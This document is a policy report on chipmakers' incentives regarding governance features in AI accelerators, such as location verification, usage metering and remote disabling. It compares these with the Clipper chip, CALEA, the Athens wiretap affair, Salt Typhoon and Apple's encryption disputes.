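# Chipmakers' incentives and positions on governance features in AI accelerators

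## What governance features are and how a chipmaker weighs them

AI accelerators are chips built to train and run AI models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design them for sale, and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) also design their own. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. One proposed remedy is to add governance features. These are functions in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip) or its management software that let someone other than the user check or limit where the chip is or what it does. The chip's designer has to build in most of these features, so whether they exist depends largely on what designers stand to gain or lose.

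Nvidia, the largest seller, opposes controls fixed in hardware that would let an outsider shut down a chip without its user's consent, but it accepts software with which customers show where their chips are. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement of August 2025, Nvidia said that its graphics processors, or GPUs, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require non-US neoclouds, newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, to use software that verifies the identity and location of their chips.

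### The main features

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known locations. It does not affect how the chip operates.

Usage reporting covers what a chip has been doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes meters that count clock cycles or other signs of activity, and a chip that signs the totals so that an outsider can trust them. The demand for such reporting comes from rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation, such as the European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to check the figures developers report.

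An expiring operating licence is a digital permit for a set amount of work. A meter counts down the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until the owner obtains a new licence. In O'Gara and colleagues' design, the issuer signs each licence to prevent counterfeiting. The licence carries a serial number, so the owner cannot use it twice, and the identity of one chip, so it does not work on another. Intel already sells something similar for commercial reasons. Under its On Demand scheme, customers buy licences to unlock functions already in the chip.

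Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators exchanging data at high speed, so limits on linking chips together can hinder it. A chip that can exchange data quickly with only a few others remains useful for smaller jobs. The designer can fix a group of chips at the factory and restrict their communication with anything outside it, or set a cap that an authorised party can later raise or lower. Training methods that tolerate slow connections would make either version less effective.

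Remote disabling, or a kill switch, lets someone other than the user turn the chip off. Geofencing is a variant that disables some or all of the chip's functions outside an approved area. Expiring licences are closer to remote disabling than their advocates suggest, because the issuer can stop a chip by declining to renew its licence. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, states that licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability". That is right about timing, since a licence runs for a known term and the user can plan around it.

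### Keys, signatures and silicon

All of these features require a chip that can prove its identity. The root of trust is the small protected part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks its firmware. Each chip has a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside the root of trust and produces signatures. The maker can give the public key to anyone, and they can use it to check those signatures but not to forge them.

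Signed firmware uses the same mathematics. The vendor signs each release with its private key, and the chip stores the matching public key in memory that the owner cannot alter. At start-up, the root of trust checks the signature, and the chip runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Whoever holds the vendor's signing key therefore decides what firmware the chip will accept, whether or not the chip has any governance feature.

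Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity or the software it runs. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the measurement together with the number, and the verifier checks the result against the chip's public key. The random number prevents an owner from replaying an old answer. The parts for this are already on the market. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* compares the hardware roots of trust in Nvidia's Hopper generation, Google's TPU v5p and Microsoft's Azure servers.

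Of the governance features, location verification requires the fewest additions to existing chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged that security modules already on Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support it after a firmware update. James Petrie works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and once worked on firmware at Intel. He told AI Frontiers that he expected the feature to take Nvidia little work (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025).

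Whether existing chips can report usage reliably enough depends on how far the verifier trusts the owner. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But its engineers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates this route the weakest against a hostile owner. Tamper-resistant meters and operating licences that a determined owner cannot evade both need new silicon. They would take up little of the chip's area. One design that Ansari reviews spreads 10,000 security blocks of under 40,000 transistors each across a chip of 80 billion transistors, at most half a per cent of the total. Time is the larger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough of the chips in use have the feature.

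Management software can report how a cluster is wired and could in principle limit how chips are linked, but a hostile operator might bypass those limits cheaply. Encrypting the traffic between chips and rationing the keys would be harder to bypass. The H100 can encrypt its connection to the host processor but probably lacks the hardware to encrypt its faster chip-to-chip links. O'Gara and colleagues thought later generations might add that hardware anyway, because it also protects customers' models from theft.

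Chips can be disabled remotely by withholding approval of their firmware or licence during the start-up check they already perform. Making this secure is harder because customers who buy smuggled chips have physical access to them, and commercial security hardware does not generally withstand a well-funded attacker with that access, as CNAS acknowledges.

### The arithmetic of location

Satellite positioning is an unreliable way to locate a chip. IAPS estimates that faking a GPS signal costs about $200, and the signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre. Locating a chip by signal timing is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light.

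Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. A reply has to go out and back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* from server to chip obeys

*d* ≤ 300 × *t* / 2 = 150*t* km.

Light travels at about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, which tightens the bound to 100*t* km for a round trip of *t* ms. A reply that arrives after 10 ms proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, or within 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre. If the chip spent some of that time computing its answer, it is closer than the bound. With several servers, each bound defines a circle around one server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

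In an IAPS example, a chip in Tokyo responds to a server in Osaka with a one-way delay of 4.665 ms. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of the server and makes a location in China implausible. A chip in Shanghai responds with a delay of 24.24 ms, which gives a radius of 4,848 km, wide enough to include both Shanghai and all of Japan. The result also depends on the assumed signal speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's radius grows to about 1,400 km, roughly the distance from Osaka to Shanghai, so the same delay no longer rules out China. In informal trials, IAPS found that this stricter standard would often fail to clear compliant chips, perhaps more than half the time.

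A slow reply doesn't show whether a chip is near or far, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS traced one packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. Average round trips from Seoul to Shanghai and from Seoul to Bratislava both take about 350 ms, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A chip's owner can also delay a reply on purpose. The test can therefore show that a chip is close to a permitted place, but never that it is in a forbidden one. After a slow reply, an enforcer has to send someone to check.

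More precise schemes first measure how delay relates to distance on the real internet, using servers at known locations. *BFT-PoLoc* (Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage. These schemes are less secure because a private fibre line can beat typical internet delays and make a chip seem closer than it is. Only a radio or laser link could beat the fibre limit itself, and even then the 150 km rule holds.

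Timing also locates only the key that signed the reply. If an attacker extracts the key from a smuggled chip and installs it in a machine in Tokyo, the replies will come from Tokyo wherever the chip is. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead. In small-scale tests, this method re-identified up to 100% of chips.

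### Whose use, and whose key

Two distinctions explain much of how companies have behaved. The first is whether a feature constrains other people's use of the chip or the designer's own. A merchant chipmaker, which sells its chips to others, would impose these features on its customers, and sometimes it wants to. O'Gara and colleagues note that some buyers have linked Nvidia's cheaper gaming GPUs together for AI training, in breach of its terms. A chip that reported or blocked this would protect sales of Nvidia's more expensive chips. A hyperscaler that runs its own accelerators in its own buildings would be imposing the features on itself. Google already verifies remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised, but it does the checking itself, and the arrangement gives outsiders no power over it.

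Governance features also differ in whether the user, the vendor or a government holds the key, meaning the secret that authorises an action such as signing firmware, issuing a licence or turning a device off. The owner of a stolen phone who disables it remotely holds the key. Intel holds it for On Demand. Under the US government's Clipper chip proposal of 1993, officials would have had access to the keys to users' encrypted communications. The engineering can be very similar in all three cases, but buyers react to them very differently. A government that can compel a vendor to use its key has most of the control it would have if it held the key itself.

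### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Its rules define controlled accelerators by performance, under classifications 3A090 and 4A090, and a seller needs an export licence to ship them to many destinations. (An export licence is a government permission, unrelated to the digital operating licences described above.) Under the October 2023 rules, BIS presumed it would approve applications for most of the newly covered countries and deny those for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporters must also check buyers against the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organisations, but a smuggler can evade it by setting up a new shell company for a few thousand dollars. BIS has had little way of knowing where a chip went after shipment. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress,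 a think tank, called it "kind of an honor-based system" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

### What enters a vendor's decision

Engineering cost is the easiest item to estimate, and for location checks it is small. IAPS expected them to need several dozen servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty servers would cost between $0.4 million and $1.1 million over three years. Chips fetched about $37,000 apiece in one smuggling deal that AI Frontiers cites, so the servers would cost no more than about thirty such chips. The added cost matters more for cheap parts; an Infineon manager told Semiconductor Engineering that embedding location tracking would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. For features that need new silicon, the main cost to an accelerator designer is probably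 years of engineering time.

Sales lost to distrust are much harder to estimate. Nvidia argued that built-in kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and give hackers a single point to attack. Burga, who favours location checks, replies that they add no real attack surface but concedes that a shutdown function could. The distinction is technically sound, but it may matter less commercially because foreign buyers cannot easily inspect a chip and must trust the vendor about what the firmware does.

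However, a vendor could gain sales if these features made export approval easier. CNAS proposed that BIS presume approval for exports of chips with secure location verification to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and presume denial for chips without it. A vendor should not count on more than easier approval. O'Gara and colleagues, who support such features, expect that governments would want extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls. They think the features have a better chance of stopping controls from spreading to more countries.

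Location records can either reduce or increase a vendor's legal risk. They help the vendor or its customers show BIS auditors that chips are where they should be. But they also show the vendor which chips are missing, making it harder to plead ignorance if it keeps supplying the same buyer.

Chipmakers also weigh the threat of stricter rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have been diverted to places or users that their export terms forbid. Countries where smuggling is common also risk tighter controls, which would close those markets to the chipmaker. A chipmaker that thinks such measures are likely has reason to offer a mild feature of its own design first, even one it would never have built for its customers.

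## Wiretap capability required by US law, from 1993

In the early 1990s the US government tried twice to get manufacturers to build surveillance capability into communications equipment, though their customers had not asked for it. The Clipper chip of 1993 was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside government bought it. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 was compulsory, and it still applies to American telephone and broadband networks.

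### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip that would strongly encrypt telephone calls but give officials a way to decode them. Government engineers had designed the chip, and Mykotronx would program it in Torrance, California, and sell it to makers of telephone security devices. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the scheme as voluntary. Asked whether it would restrict stronger encryption by law if the scheme failed, the administration left the question to a later policy review.

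The scheme worked by key escrow, meaning that third parties held copies of the keys. Each chip had its own 80-bit key *K*, made from two components of the same length:

*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂,

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One component alone reveals nothing about *K*. The chip encrypted each call with a temporary key, then sent a copy of that temporary key, itself encrypted with *K*, along with the call. Police with a wiretap order identified the chip from its serial number and asked each key holder for its component. Under Justice Department procedures that Godwin (1994), in *reno_key_escrow.statement (fwd)*, circulated online, the components would come together only inside a decryption device, which would lose its power to decode that chip's calls when the order expired.

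The White House had promised that two "independent entities" would hold the components. In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno chose the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to a timeline by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, so the split protected against one dishonest employee more than against the government as a whole.

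AT&T was the first large company to adopt the Clipper chip. In 1992 it had announced a telephone security device that used DES, a published encryption standard without escrow, but on the day of the White House announcement it said it would use Clipper instead. The government had ways to reward companies that adopted Clipper. The Attorney General planned to buy several thousand Clipper devices, a large order in a very small market. Officials also controlled exports of encryption equipment and expected to approve licences, case by case, for US companies that wanted to use Clipper devices abroad. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that the administration would use its leverage to make every telephone equipment vendor adopt the same standard.

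Private buyers had little reason to choose a device whose keys the government held when they could get DES without government-held keys. Foreign buyers had even less, since both key holders were American agencies. Cryptographers objected that they could not examine the algorithm because it was classified. NIST invited a few outside experts to review it, and they reported favourably in July 1993, but their review could not resolve the objection about who held the keys. In December a coalition of companies and civil liberties groups wrote to urge the White House to lift export controls on mass-market encryption. McCandlish (1993), in *DPSWG Crypto-Policy Statement to White House*, denied press reports that the coalition was offering a deal on Clipper, which it considered "not viable" as first proposed.

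The administration made Clipper a federal standard in February 1994, although nearly all of the roughly 300 comments in a public consultation opposed it. The White House (1994) also promised faster procedures for encryption exports and said it would examine alternatives to the chip. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The government remained the main customer for AT&T's device. Officials then proposed escrow schemes for software, tied to export licences, which industry also resisted. The government declassified the chip's algorithm in 1998 and relaxed most encryption export controls in 2000.

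### What CALEA requires

Police had a separate problem with calls that nobody had encrypted. Digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones were making wiretaps harder to carry out. In October 1994 the U.S. Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, which gave telephone carriers four years to make their networks capable of four things:

- isolating one subscriber's calls and letting the government intercept them, under a court order or other lawful authority;
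- isolating call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled;
- delivering both to a government site away from the carrier's premises;
- doing all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of communications outside the order.

If officials have authority only to record the numbers a subscriber calls or is called from, the Act bars the carrier from giving them information that discloses the subscriber's physical location, beyond what the telephone number itself reveals. Section 105 requires a carrier employee to take part in activating any interception within the carrier's switching premises. This differs from Clipper, where government agencies held the keys.

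CALEA exempts information services, a category that includes electronic messaging and stored data. It also does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's communications unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A company that designs its product so that only the user holds the key therefore has no duty under CALEA to decrypt the user's communications.

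Equipment makers have a narrower duty than carriers. Carriers must ensure that their networks can perform interceptions, while manufacturers must supply the features that carriers using their equipment need for this, "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge". Manufacturers can therefore sell the wiretap feature as a product. Law enforcement agencies may not require carriers or manufacturers to use a specific design, or prohibit a manufacturer from adopting a feature.

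Under the law's safe harbour, a company meets its duty if it complies with a published technical standard for interception adopted by an industry association. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set a different one. If there is no standard, companies may launch new services but must still meet the duty.

Only a court can order a company to comply with the Act itself. The court must first find that investigators have no reasonable alternative and that compliance is, or would have been, reasonably achievable. A companion provision in the federal criminal code allows a civil penalty against manufacturers as well as carriers of up to $10,000 for each day of violation after the order.

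Congress also authorised $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998, mainly to modify equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. If the Attorney General declined to pay for such a modification, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced it or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment compliant, but they could ask the FCC to find that compliance was not reasonably achievable, on grounds that included cost and the effect on competition. If the FCC agreed, the government had to pay the extra cost or accept the equipment as it was.

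### Disputes over standards, cost and scope

The telephone industry published its interception standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. The FBI thought the standard left out important functions and asked the FCC to add nine. Privacy groups thought it already disclosed too much, especially the location of the antenna handling a mobile call. In 1999 the FCC accepted the location requirement and added six of the FBI's nine functions. The following year a federal appeals court, in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC*, upheld the location requirement but struck down four of the additions, partly because the FCC had not properly weighed cost and privacy. The FCC restored all four in 2002, more than three years after the original deadline for compliance. J-STD-025 still provides a safe harbour under the FCC's *Assistance capability requirements* (2020).

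Carriers argued that $500 million was too little. The FBI spent much of the money on licences for wiretap software from the companies that made telephone switches. The licences let carriers use the software for free and made CALEA a source of revenue for the manufacturers.

In 2005 the FCC extended the Act to broadband providers that own their networks and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. The FCC relied on a clause covering any service that replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service". Universities and other opponents sued, arguing that Congress had exempted information services, but they lost in the appeals court in 2006 by two votes to one. The newly covered carriers had to pay their own compliance costs.

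A chipmaker worried that a mild requirement will grow can point to CALEA, because the FCC widened the law's scope without a new vote in Congress. But Congress has never removed the law's encryption exemption, despite the FBI's repeated requests for access to encrypted data.

### The Athens affair

The best-documented abuse of a built-in wiretap function happened in Greece, where CALEA does not apply. From August 2004 to March 2005, unknown intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people on the Vodafone Greece network. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, and an employee of the US embassy. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

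Vodafone's switches came from the Swedish company Ericsson, whose interception product had two parts. One, inside the switch, copied a call and sent the copy to the police. The other was management software in which the operator's staff entered each authorised tap. Auditors could compare the taps in the switch with those entered in the software, and a tap that appeared only in the switch was probably illegal.

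Vodafone had not bought the interception option, but a routine software upgrade in early 2003 installed the call-copying function on its switches without the management software. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account that operators had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate the feature. The intruders activated it without any of these. They modified 29 blocks of the switch's code, sent copies of the calls to their own mobile phones, and hid the changes from the commands that technicians used to list running programs. Without the management software, Vodafone had no list of authorised taps to check against.

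The intruders accidentally gave themselves away in January 2005, when one switch began logging errors about undelivered text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson reported the unauthorised software on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed four days later, which probably warned the intruders. Greek authorities fined Vodafone €76 million, but nobody had identified the culprits when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote about the case in 2007.

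The affair shows that leaving a built-in interception function dormant is a weak safeguard, though not that such functions are easy to abuse, since the intruders needed great skill and perhaps help from an insider. Ericsson had also supplied the function before the Greek decree on interception procedures took effect on 10 March 2005. A manufacturer that sells one product worldwide may deliver a capability to customers who have not asked for it or prepared to supervise it.

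### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 American officials and journalists disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers, whom Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had spent months inside US telephone networks. The hackers breached at least nine US carriers, including Verizon and AT&T. Many commentators blamed CALEA. In December EPIC's *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) called it "widely believed" that the hackers had exploited the access CALEA required.

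The public evidence firmly supports a narrower claim, that the hackers reached carriers' interception systems. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that they breached the interception systems of several carriers.

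A senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems were not necessarily the hackers' first point of entry in all cases, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two victims, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. This is evidence against the popular account that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, but it covers only two companies, and the official's wording leaves open a different route at others. The Congressional Research Service, in *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), noted that the government had not publicly disclosed the hackers' methods. Officials have also not said whether the hackers used the interception function to listen to calls.

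The networks had many other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that a study commissioned by CISA and completed in June 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks. One was SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange signals. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in.

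CALEA gave the intruders something more valuable to find, even if it was not how they got in. A foreign intelligence service can learn from interception records which of its agents the FBI is watching. The FBI's own systems attract intruders for the same reason. According to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’*, the FBI notified Congress in March 2026 of a breach in a system holding records of whom its targets had called, which the attackers reached through an internet provider's vendor. CPO Magazine found no clear link between that breach and Salt Typhoon.

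### Carriers' duty to protect the systems

CALEA requires carriers to build interception systems but contains little about securing the networks around them. On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 obliged carriers to protect their networks against all unauthorised interception. In practice, that meant basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring multifactor authentication and fixing known flaws. The FCC also proposed that a wide range of communications companies adopt plans for managing cybersecurity risks.

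A new FCC majority rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2025. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC argued that section 105 concerns only interceptions within a carrier's switching premises, and that the agency could not enforce its reading of the Act without first making rules. It preferred voluntary cooperation, citing carriers' promises to fix flaws faster and share more information. Yet it acknowledged in the same order that Salt Typhoon exploited publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", the kind of failing the earlier ruling had addressed. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), carriers' trade groups welcomed the 2–1 vote.

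The rescission still stands. In February 2026 an FBI official said threats from Salt Typhoon were "still very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced the latest proposal in Congress, which would create voluntary security practices and an optional certificate, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Many of the measures that would protect the compulsory interception capability therefore remain voluntary.

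### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

CALEA applied to carriers serving customers in the United States. Every competing carrier had the same duty, and subscribers who disliked it could not easily choose a carrier that the law didn't cover. AI chips are exported, so they are more like Clipper devices. A US mandate could bind every American chip designer but not Chinese ones, and a foreign buyer might prefer a chip that no American agency or company could check.

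How many buyers would switch depends on the alternatives. In 1993 anyone could get DES in software, cheaply and with no loss of quality. Buyers of advanced accelerators have far fewer substitutes, and switching to another maker's chips means rewriting software. These differences make Clipper's failure weaker evidence about lost chip sales than it first appears, although Nvidia cited it when rejecting kill switches in 2025.

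Location verification also exposes different information from Clipper and CALEA, which gave officials access to what people said and whom they called. It reveals nothing about the work a chip is doing. Someone who broke into a location service could map data centres or falsify the results, which would help a spy or a smuggler, but could not read a customer's models through it. The Athens affair is a closer parallel for remote disabling and expiring licences, because an intruder could use these built-in functions against the chip's owner. It is also a warning about adding dormant functions to firmware without giving customers a way to see when someone uses them.

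CALEA included a safe harbour and money for old equipment, while the main proposals for AI chips offer no reimbursement. But copying CALEA's fund would do little for a chipmaker. The fund covered the direct costs of developing and installing features and training staff to use them, and those costs are small for location checks. It did not compensate anyone for lost customers, which chipmakers say is the loss they fear most.

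## Apple's refusals to unlock phones and backups, from 2016

CALEA left phone makers free to sell encryption they could not undo. In 2016 the US government instead tried to use a court order to make Apple write software that would weaken the security of one of its phones. The government needed Apple because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. Accelerator makers have the same control over their chips' firmware.

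### The San Bernardino order

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered Farook's iPhone 5C, which belonged to his employer, the county. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but it lacked the passcode, and ten wrong guesses could erase the data.

On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, signed an order that government lawyers had drafted. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* told Apple to provide help that would:

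- bypass or disable the auto-erase function;
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless link;
- remove any delay that the phone's software added between guesses.

This made guessing the passcode practical but did not break the phone's encryption. According to Apple's security guide, the hardware itself delayed each guess by about 80 milliseconds. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes about 13 minutes, and trying all one million six-digit codes takes about 22 hours.

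The order suggested a software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and not change its stored data. Apple would code the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. It could also propose another method, or object within five business days.

Apple's server adds a phone's identifier to an operating system before signing it, so altering the file to suit another phone would invalidate the signature. In a footnote to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), prosecutors said that the FBI could not itself modify the phone's software without Apple's source code and private signing key. They had not demanded either because they expected Apple to find that less acceptable, but they suggested that handing them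 over might save Apple's programmers some work. They cited a 2014 appeal ruling that upheld sanctions on a company for failing to comply with an order that included surrendering an encryption key. Apple (2016) called the footnote an implicit threat with "catastrophic security implications".

### The legal test and the arguments

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work, as long as the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The leading case on using the Act against a company is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order compelling the company to help the FBI use a pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials, in an illegal gambling investigation.

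Later courts drew three factors from the decision: how closely a company is connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order imposes, and how necessary its help is. All three went against the telephone company. The suspects were using its lines, and the FBI had found nowhere else to install a pen register without alerting them. The company was a regulated utility that already used such devices to check bills and detect fraud, and the order provided for payment.

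The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Apple remained closely connected to its phones long after selling them, because it kept control by signing every operating system update and every app. Apple answered that it did not own the phone and had no way to access its data, and that a software licence did not connect it to a customer's crimes.

The dispute over burden was partly about labour, and on that point alone the government had the better argument. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to create the operating system the government wanted. Prosecutors replied that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and revenue of over $200 billion a year, and that the government would pay reasonable costs. They also cited a 1980 appeal ruling that required a telephone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple pointed out that the telephone company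 already had the tracing function and used it for its own purposes, whereas Apple would have to create something it thought too dangerous to exist.

Apple's larger objection was the danger to other users. Its engineer Erik Neuenschwander said that Apple writes one operating system for each phone model and adds a phone's identifier only at installation. Once the software existed, he said, Apple or an intruder with enough access could adapt it to another phone of the same model in minutes. Prosecutors replied that the code never had to leave Apple, which already guarded its source code and signing key. They added that a thief without the key could not make the software run on another phone.

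Both descriptions were accurate. The signature protected other phones from a thief who stole only the software, but not from further court orders, since Apple could sign a new version each time. FBI Director James Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases. The government answered that judges should weigh each order separately. Apple had also warned that the same reading of the Act could support orders to switch on a phone's microphone or camera, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016).

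Apple argued that code is speech and that the First Amendment forbids the government to compel it. It said that having to sign the software would make matters worse, because a signature endorses the code. Prosecutors said the order regulated conduct, with only an incidental effect on speech, and that nobody outside Apple would ever read the code. They added that courts routinely compel people to speak, for instance as witnesses. The endorsement claim is the weaker part of Apple's case, since everyone would have known that Apple was signing under orders. But a phone accepts a compelled signature just as it accepts a willing one, which is why users rely on the signature.

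### The Brooklyn ruling

A magistrate judge in New York had meanwhile reached the opposite conclusion from Pym. Drug enforcement agents there wanted Apple to unlock an iPhone 5s belonging to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty to a methamphetamine conspiracy. The phone ran iOS 7, an older operating system, and Apple could already bypass its passcode. Apple had done this for the government at least 70 times and had supplied the wording for the court orders. Apple began to object only after the judge, James Orenstein, declined in October 2015 to rule without hearing from the company.

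On 29 February, Orenstein (2016) refused the government's request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist*. He found that Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not done so, and that an order granting it anyway would not be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", as the All Writs Act requires. He added that even if the Act did apply, all three *New York Telephone* factors would favour Apple.

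The judge's reasoning about burden matters most for other manufacturers. He wrote that the order would not be unreasonable if only unpaid costs counted. But he also counted Apple's interest in keeping its customers' trust, its objection to defeating a protection it had sold them, and the dozen or so similar applications then pending. At the hearing, he had asked whether a court could use the government's theory to force a drug company to supply lethal injections against its conscience. Prosecutors said it would depend on the facts, which he took as a sign that their theory had no clear limit.

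Orenstein also doubted that the government needed Apple's help. In another Brooklyn case, prosecutors had said that Homeland Security investigators had a tool for bypassing iPhone passcodes, but in Feng's case they said the tool might trigger the erase function. He concluded that they had made too many conflicting statements for him to rely on any of them.

The government appealed on 7 March. On 22 April it told the court that someone had supplied the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. The appeal ended without a ruling.

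### How the California case ended

Prosecutors told Pym on 10 March that the FBI could not unlock Farook's phone without Apple. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, they asked to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone. A week later they said the FBI had the data and asked Pym to cancel the order.

The Justice Department's inspector general examined the episode in a March 2018 report. He found that FBI officials had not made false statements to Congress or the court about the bureau's capabilities, but that the unit seeking a way into the phone had not asked everyone who might help. The head of another FBI unit knew a contractor that had nearly finished a suitable technique, but contacted the contractor only around the time the government was preparing its application. One senior official told investigators of a concern that the first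 unit's chief had preferred beating Apple in court to finding a technical solution.

No higher court has settled whether the All Writs Act can compel a manufacturer to write and sign software that defeats its own product's security. Pym issued her order before Apple had responded and never ruled on its objections. Orenstein explained his ruling more fully, but a magistrate judge's decision does not bind other courts. A chipmaker's lawyers therefore could not promise customers that the company would win such a case.

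### The British order on iCloud backups

Apple's next major dispute concerned backups stored in iCloud. Apple normally holds the keys to these backups and can hand over their contents when the law requires. Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature introduced in 2022, keeps the keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even under a lawful order, as The Record explains.

In January 2025 the British government issued Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to change its services. The Washington Post revealed it on 7 February. According to an explainer by FIPR (2025), a British technology policy group, the order covered users worldwide, and recipients may not disclose such notices even to the US Congress. A later tribunal document described a demand that went beyond Advanced Data Protection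 to all data stored on iCloud. Computer Weekly noted that the document rested on "assumed facts", which a court adopts for argument's sake when the real ones are secret.

Later in February Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off. Apple did not build a new way to get into users' data, but British users went back to backups that Apple can read, so the government gained much of the access it wanted to their data. The withdrawal did not satisfy the demand for data on users elsewhere. Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

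American officials objected that Britain was demanding access to Americans' data. President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China. On 19 August 2025 the United States announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The agreement mainly protected Americans. By October the Financial Times was reporting a new order limited to British users, which EFF (2025) said was no better.

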